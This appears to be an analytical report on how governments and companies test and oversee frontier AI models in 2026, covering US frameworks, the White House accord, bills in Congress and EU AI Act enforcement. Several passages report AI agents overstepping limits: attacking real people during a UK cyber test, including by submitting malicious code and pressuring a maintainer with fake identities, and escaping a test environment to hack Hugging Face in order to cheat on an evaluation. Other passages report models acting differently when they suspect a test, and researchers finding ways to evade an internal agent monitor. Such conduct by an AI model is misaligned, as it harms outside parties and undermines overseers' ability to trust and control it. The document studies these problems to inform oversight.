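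The order does not oblige companies to take part, and it expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Companies face no penalty for staying out, but Levi and colleagues warn that those that do may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. They consider the American approach comparatively light-touch and think AISI has a more institutionalised role in testing than any body under the order, although companies also give AISI access voluntarily.

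The administration argues that the scheme should be voluntary because the United States is competing for the lead in AI and mandatory approval would slow its companies down. MoFo adds that the order gives the private sector a critical role in finding and managing cyber risks. CAISI's record offers some support for the voluntary approach, since by May 2026 it had agreements with five leading developers without any law to compel them. The British experience shows that voluntary testing can still miss a model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic later gave AISI a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

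### The unpublished framework of August 2026

Officials presented the resulting framework at the White House on August 4 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish the framework. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people familiar with the briefing, whose accounts appear in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

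By these accounts, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They want models as close to launch as possible and hold them in high-security environments that log all access. The preference for nearly finished models makes sense given how much the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview changed AISI's estimate. It also means the government learns about a model late, after the developer's own staff may have been using it for months. The framework reportedly limits employees' access during the review, but not before it starts.

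Critics object to the secrecy for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argues that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, fears that officials are secretly creating what is in practice a licensing system. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress and co-sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the job, where outsiders can see and question it.

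Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since published test questions would help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on them. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the list of trusted partners. Unless officials publish both, outsiders cannot check whether similar companies are treated alike, and smaller developers cannot tell whether the scheme covers them.

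The reported omission of open-weight models is a more serious gap. Nolan points out that it excludes the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. A month of government testing would arguably be more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a developer can still restrict a closed model after release. However, a voluntary American scheme could not have made Chinese companies submit their models, and the government can still test those models once they are available, as CAISI did with Kimi K3. The omission therefore matters most for open-weight developers who would be willing to take part.

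Those developers disagree about whether it helps them. They face fewer hurdles than the leaders, which could let them catch up, but they may lose customers who prefer a model that looks "government-approved". Smaller and open-source laboratories also worry that a few dominant companies are shaping the rules in private and will benefit from them. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and some partners will get access to the most powerful models before their competitors do. Outsiders cannot check whether the framework favours large companies on purpose.

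### The AISI incident of July 2026

A government test can put people at risk. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems during a cyber evaluation. The evaluation compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. Staff reviewed the records and found that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

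Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. They occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

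The models had not broken out of a sealed environment. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI lists several further causes:

- In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its permitted scope.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outside systems and people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need telling.
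- AISI had no monitoring designed to watch an evaluation while it ran.
- AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as they improved.

The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, since some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence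 even when a model has written that the situation is not real.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It had resumed most testing by October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had also tightened control of internet access, started monitoring runs in progress, and changed how it designs evaluations. Staff must now justify internet access each time, and they check that each task can be solved in the intended way. For the GPT-6 Astra test, AISI used other AI models to simulate the whole scenario, so none of the agent's actions could reach a real system.

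The pause also shows a drawback of relying on a few expert testers. For about two months, AISI could not run the evaluations that matter most for hacking, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 during that time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed similar accidents in the summer of 2026, in which models under test reached other organisations' systems. Nolan reports that a configuration error by Irregular, an outside company running the evaluation, caused Meta's incident.

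### Models that recognise a test

Simulating everything makes a test safer, but it may also make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested, which worsens the problem of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness that a model puts into words from awareness that researchers can detect only in its internal activity. Both matter because a model might behave differently when it believes a situation is real.

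Claude Mythos 5.2 is an extreme case among recent models. In 96% of cases in AISI's testing, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that AISI published in December as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

This could mislead testers. Suppose they run a model 100 times and it considers the possibility of a test in 96 of those runs. If it behaved perfectly in those 96 and badly in two of the other four, the testers might report a failure rate of 2%. The rate could be close to 50% among ordinary users who gave the model no reason to suspect a test, though four runs are far too few to estimate it.

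No published result shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves like the model in this example. A model can consider that it may be in a test without being convinced of it, and it may behave the same either way. Anthropic has tried to come closer to measuring how awareness of a test affects behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of its safety audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

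As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it expects to be watched, but the July incident suggests that it may also behave worse if it decides that the people it could harm do not exist. Testers therefore cannot correct their results by assuming that real behaviour is worse than test behaviour.

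Testers could compare how a model behaves when the same task looks more or less like a test, or monitor it after release. But monitoring is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. It found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

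### Cryptography and voluntary disclosure

Governments sometimes learn about a dangerous capability from its developer. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography that they had found in research with their models. The companies say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The NSA then asked both companies to pause the research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026).

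*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) said that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. It did not announce a pause. The June order allows the NSA director to designate a model, but neither the order nor the designation lets the agency stop a company's research.

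This kind of disclosure depends on a company recognising what it has found and choosing to report it. It also reaches only the government the company decides to tell, although people everywhere rely on much the same cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

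## The White House accord and outside auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement in which six American companies promised to control the risks of their frontier models and to let outsiders check those controls. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg (who drafted the accord) for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

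The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Elsewhere the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order signed on the same day as the accord directed federal agencies to use the new term but left the legal definitions of AI unchanged. The accord therefore covers the frontier models that these companies train and sell today.

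*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reproduces most of the accord's text, which sets out four layers of oversight but no dates. On December 3, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
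|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | In place by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
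| Board committee | Independent directors receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed | First meeting by January 31, 2027, if possible |

The dates are in an awkward order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The standards are also internal, so each company may end up with its own. The board committee may meet on the day the standards are due, when there will be little compliance to review. The companies only "will aim to" hold that meeting, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

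The accord has no penalty for a breach. If an auditor finds a broken control, the finding goes to the board committee, which is supposed to get the control repaired. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force has since told companies to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The accord gives it no means of acting on that warning. Stronger measures may follow. Gold (2026) writes in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force has until about mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI, and that it has commissioned a report that covers "model control and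 accountability". Trump is also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

### What an audit can find that a test cannot

A capability evaluation needs little more than the model. AISI could establish that GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into the Zero Energy range without knowing anything about how OpenAI is run, but it could not learn from that test whether OpenAI would notice the model doing the same on the company's own network, or whether anyone would act on the alert. That depends on the company's logs, software and staff, which an outside organisation examines in an external audit of the company's safety claims and internal controls.

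*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a three-week test of the system that OpenAI uses to watch AI agents working inside the company. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had deep access to the system and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found a gap that no test of the models themselves would have exposed. When they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

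Suppose a company claims it monitors all its agents' work. An auditor could draw 100 runs at random from the company's records and look for each one in the monitoring logs. If the monitor had missed 2% of runs, the sample would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The auditor could then have an agent break a rule on purpose and time the response. But if a whole category of runs is missing from the records, no sample drawn from them will reveal the gap. Inspectors had this problem in Iraq when they checked only the material the state had declared.

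Auditors can also check how managers respond to safety warnings. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could likewise overrule an internal team of the kind the accord requires. An outside auditor who could read the warnings and interview the people who wrote them might be able to alert the board.

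However, a company can pass an audit by running every control as written and still release a dangerous model because the controls are poor. Audits and capability tests therefore have to be used together, but the accord does not clearly distinguish them. It lets a company choose an "auditor or evaluator", so a firm that mostly tests models might qualify. The evaluator must assess the controls, but the accord does not specify how deeply.

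*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, tries to specify how deep an audit should go. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. It proposes four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The accord does not specify a level, so a company could meet its promise with a short review.

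### What makes an auditor independent

The accord calls for an "independent" auditor without defining the word. A well-known failure in financial auditing involved Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after hiding debts and losses in partnerships it kept off its balance sheet. Andersen had approved the accounts, and objecting to them would have put about $52 million a year in fees at risk.

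Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors now choose and oversee them, rather than the managers whose work is being audited. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The law also created a board to inspect audit firms and allows prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. The accord's internal controls, outside auditor and committee of independent directors closely resemble this system, but the accord has no equivalent of the inspection board or the prison terms.

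The accord is also vague about who chooses the auditor. The company "partners" with one, which could mean that managers pick it and the board committee only reads the report. Independent directors also offer less protection at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

Some of the best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a random half of the factories, auditors were assigned at random, were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings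 rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of payment. It is also easier to recheck smoke readings than the quality of an AI company's monitoring. Still, the six signatories could copy the scheme cheaply by paying into a shared fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

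Access is harder to arrange. An auditor needs access to the unreleased models a company uses internally, the logs of what they did, and the staff who were supposed to monitor them. Companies reasonably worry that weights and trade secrets will leak. But secrecy is a weak reason to refuse access altogether, because auditors can do much of this work on the company's premises and equipment, and the METR researchers found serious gaps in three weeks.

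The accord is weakest on publication. Zuckerberg described auditors who report to company boards, and the text names no other recipient, although it promises to give customers and the public confidence. Financial auditors solve this problem by publishing a short opinion in a standard form and keeping their working papers confidential. An AI auditor could do the same without revealing weaknesses to attackers. But a financial auditor's opinion is useful because companies follow common accounting rules. If every AI company writes its own minimum standards, two clean opinions may mean different things. Foreign governments, which have no seat on these boards, would learn only what the companies decided to publish.

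### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

The White House had tried something similar on July 21, 2023, when President Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments included security testing done partly by independent experts. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

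Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded all 16 companies from their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have scored zero for not disclosing their security measures rather than for having poor security, since the study could credit only public information. Even so, the results show that two years after the commitments, outsiders could not tell whether most of the companies were protecting their model weights as promised.

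In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The signatories included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, whereas the 2026 accord has only American signatories. Many of the companies published such plans. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its safety documentation weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it was honouring them, and the dispute went no further because nobody had the authority to rule on it.

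The 2026 accord improves on both by requiring a particular kind of outside check and, since December, a date for hiring someone to do it. It doesn't settle who holds the companies to their promises, a question O'Brien and Miller raised in 2023.

### The case for and against a voluntary accord

The main argument for the accord is speed. The idea came out of a conversation at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and the companies signed about a week later. A treaty takes years, and some states never join. The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, which is easier than amending a law. Voluntary practices can also lead to compulsory ones, since legislators can copy what has worked. The signatories accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, but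 David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, spoke as though it had largely settled the matter, saying that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Critics of voluntary accords can argue that this one is weakest when it is needed, because a company that is behind in the race or expects an embarrassing audit has the most to gain from delay and faces no penalty for it. Mascellino (2026) confirms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. General law is a partial substitute. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a false public claim about an audit could bring legal trouble. But a company that commissions a shallow audit and makes no claims about it would run little risk.

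Because of the deadlines, anyone can ask the six companies to name their auditors from January 1, 2027, and a refusal would suggest that a company has none. This check is useful, but it shows only whether an auditor exists.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals that would replace promises with legal duties. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI. All three would also set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

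Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has the fewest rules. The government could block a dangerous model, but the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might have trouble predicting what would get its model blocked.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is the kind of preclearance that Trump's June order expressly ruled out. Under the other approach, officials have to find a reason to intervene.

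The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models that staff are already using but the public is not. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability could be hard to assign in cases like the AISI incident in July, when AISI was running Anthropic's model without the company's cyber filters. The act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so the accord would be the main check for a long period even if the act passed quickly.

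As of December 4, 2026, none of the three was law. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The bills would also need the signature of a president who has resisted new AI safety rules, or enough votes to override a veto. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

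## The European Union's AI Office and its legal powers

The European Union already has a law of the kind that Congress is debating. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, power over companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the 27 member states. The Commission exercises that power through its AI Office in Brussels. National regulators oversee many other uses of AI, but only the Commission can enforce the rules for these models, so the Office is an existing example of a monitor that works above the national level.

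The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to deal with the Office.

### Duties under the AI Act

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-weight models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

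Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so they can learn this before training ends. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

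SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* and the rest of that article set out four extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The provider runs the evaluation itself, and the Office normally starts from those results, whereas AISI routinely tests models with its own staff.

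### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify which tests are enough or how many days "undue delay" allows. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, fills in such details. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, including model developers, academics, member-state officials and civil society groups. The experts released several drafts for comment and finished about two months late. The Commission and the member states then judged the Code adequate. Developers could lobby the drafters but, unlike Zuckerberg with the White House accord, did not write the text.

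The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each company to adopt a framework that defines levels of risk and specifies which ones the company would accept. For each model, the company analyses at least four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends the Office a report. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

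The chapter also sets deadlines for a first incident report. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines are much firmer than anything in the American accord. The risk limits are less firm because each company still proposes its own, as the signatories of the Seoul promises did.

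The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list, from August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

The Code gives no "presumption of conformity", as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms, so a signatory can follow it and still have to defend its compliance, though it can use the Code to make its case. A company that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the wording of Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as Google but has to design its own way of meeting them and persuade officials that it works. In its *General FAQ*,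 the European Commission promises signatories "increased trust", and under the Act it must consider their commitments when it sets a fine.

### From an information request to a fine

Suppose a company reports that its new model cannot carry out a cyberattack alone, and a whistleblower tells the Office that internal tests showed that it can. The Office would probably begin by asking the company for the test records. It can fine a company that ignores such a request or gives a false or incomplete answer.

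If the records do not settle the matter, the Commission can demand access to the model. It can also demand access to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to ask for the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials can order the company to stop logging what they do, which would keep it from collecting the test questions and training its next model on them. They can also inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and this might help them find out whether the model recognises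 a test. AISI and CAISI, by contrast, have only the access that developers agree to give them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Before it does, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but cannot choose one. These rules are much stricter than the White House accord, which leaves "independent" undefined. They may also make recruitment difficult, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that build them.

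If the evaluation confirms the whistleblower's account, the Commission can order the company to meet its duties and, where the concern is serious and well supported, to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The company may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make those binding. If the case is urgent and the evidence at first sight points to a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

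Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has five years to act, and each formal step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

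Withdrawal works best on a closed model, because the company can switch off European access on its own servers. A recall of an open-weight model could do little more than remove it from the official download pages.

### The enforcement dates and the simplification package

The duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties began for newly released general-purpose models |
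| July 27, 2026 | The simplification law took effect |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission gained its powers to demand information and access, order measures and impose fines |
| August 10, 2026 | The detailed procedure for evaluations and fines took effect |
| August 2, 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel for the year in between. That plan seems to have done little to fill the gap, since the Commission was still describing the panel's first meeting as recent when the year ended.

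The Commission proposed the simplification law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The law postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the duties for general-purpose models in place but removed the Commission's option of approving a code of practice through a legal act of its own.

The law also gave the Office stronger powers over AI systems (finished products such as ChatGPT) when the same company built both the product and its underlying model. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company that refused to comply for 219 days could owe 3% of its annual turnover, as much as the maximum fine for breaching the model rules.

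These inspection powers come closest to those of the IAEA, but they exist to enforce the rules for products, so the Office cannot use them solely to check whether a developer is meeting its duties for the underlying model. They also apply only within the EU, so officials could enter OpenAI's office in Dublin but not a data centre in Texas where the company trains its models.

### The first requests

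On August 24, 2026, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU. The Office also asked companies whose models pose systemic risk about their extra duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that she said the Office had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

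The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline a simple request but may not answer falsely. The Act's rules for models have no such exception, and a company can be fined for failing to comply with an information request.

Two incidents gave the Office something specific to ask about. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained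 that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively.

The Commission's language then became sharper. On September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On October 14 Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Officials wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

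By early December 2026, four months after the new powers took effect, the Commission's only publicly known use of them was to request information. It had announced no breach or fine against a model provider. Four months is short by the Commission's standards, since it took about two years to fine the social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. A similar pace would be a problem for AI models, because a developer may replace the model under investigation several times before the case ends.

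### Staff and testing capacity

Published staff numbers vary depending on which staff are counted. Before the Office's powers began, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan puts the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission then announced 38 more for monitoring AI companies.

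Even at the higher count of 40 people, the safety unit is small for its job. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the compute threshold by mid-2025, which would have left little more than one person per model, and there are more such models now. The simplification law calls on the Commission to give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise but does not set a number.

The Office makes up for some of this with outside expertise. It has invited bids for contracts to provide technical help with safety evaluations, including one for tests of AI agents, and it takes part in joint tests with AI institutes from other countries. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises it on model testing. The Scientific Panel includes Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who all helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. At a special meeting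 on October 9, the panel discussed models escaping control. Its members warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The AI Office has wider legal access than AISI but no comparable public record of difficult tests, so it is unclear whether it could run an evaluation as demanding as AISI's.

### Compute as a legal trigger

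The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold has drawn criticism since before the Act took effect. Sara Hooker argued in a 2024 paper that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will often pick out the wrong models. GPT-4 is above the threshold, although much smaller models now outperform it. Missing a capable model is the more dangerous error. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year, a developer could match a two-year-old model that had just reached the threshold with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold.

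That same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter. They argued that a regulator can use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, but should not use it alone to decide what precautions a company must take. A developer can also estimate compute before the model exists, which is a practical advantage over test scores. The European Commission adds in its guidelines that the threshold is aimed at the most advanced models, and that training one of that size costs tens of millions of euros. Small firms and university laboratories are therefore unlikely to cross it by accident.

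The Act mostly follows this approach. It lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the quality of its training data, its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. Both powers are good in principle, but designation requires officials to notice a capable model that nobody had to report, and changing the threshold requires them to keep up with technical progress. The Office has to depend more on the compute figure if it has little testing capacity of its own.

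### Models outside the European market

The AI Act regulates what companies put on the market. It excludes research, testing and development before that point. The recitals, which guide courts in reading the law, also exempt some models that a company uses only internally. Yet a model can cause harm before anyone sells it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped. A Commission official answered that the Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

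The text gives the Commission some support, because the duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development. But Scannell's reading fits the exemption better, at least for a model that has never been on sale. A court may have to decide. Even if the Commission wins, its argument covers only models that get out of the company. A developer could use a more capable model internally for months, and the Office might learn little about it as long as nothing went wrong.

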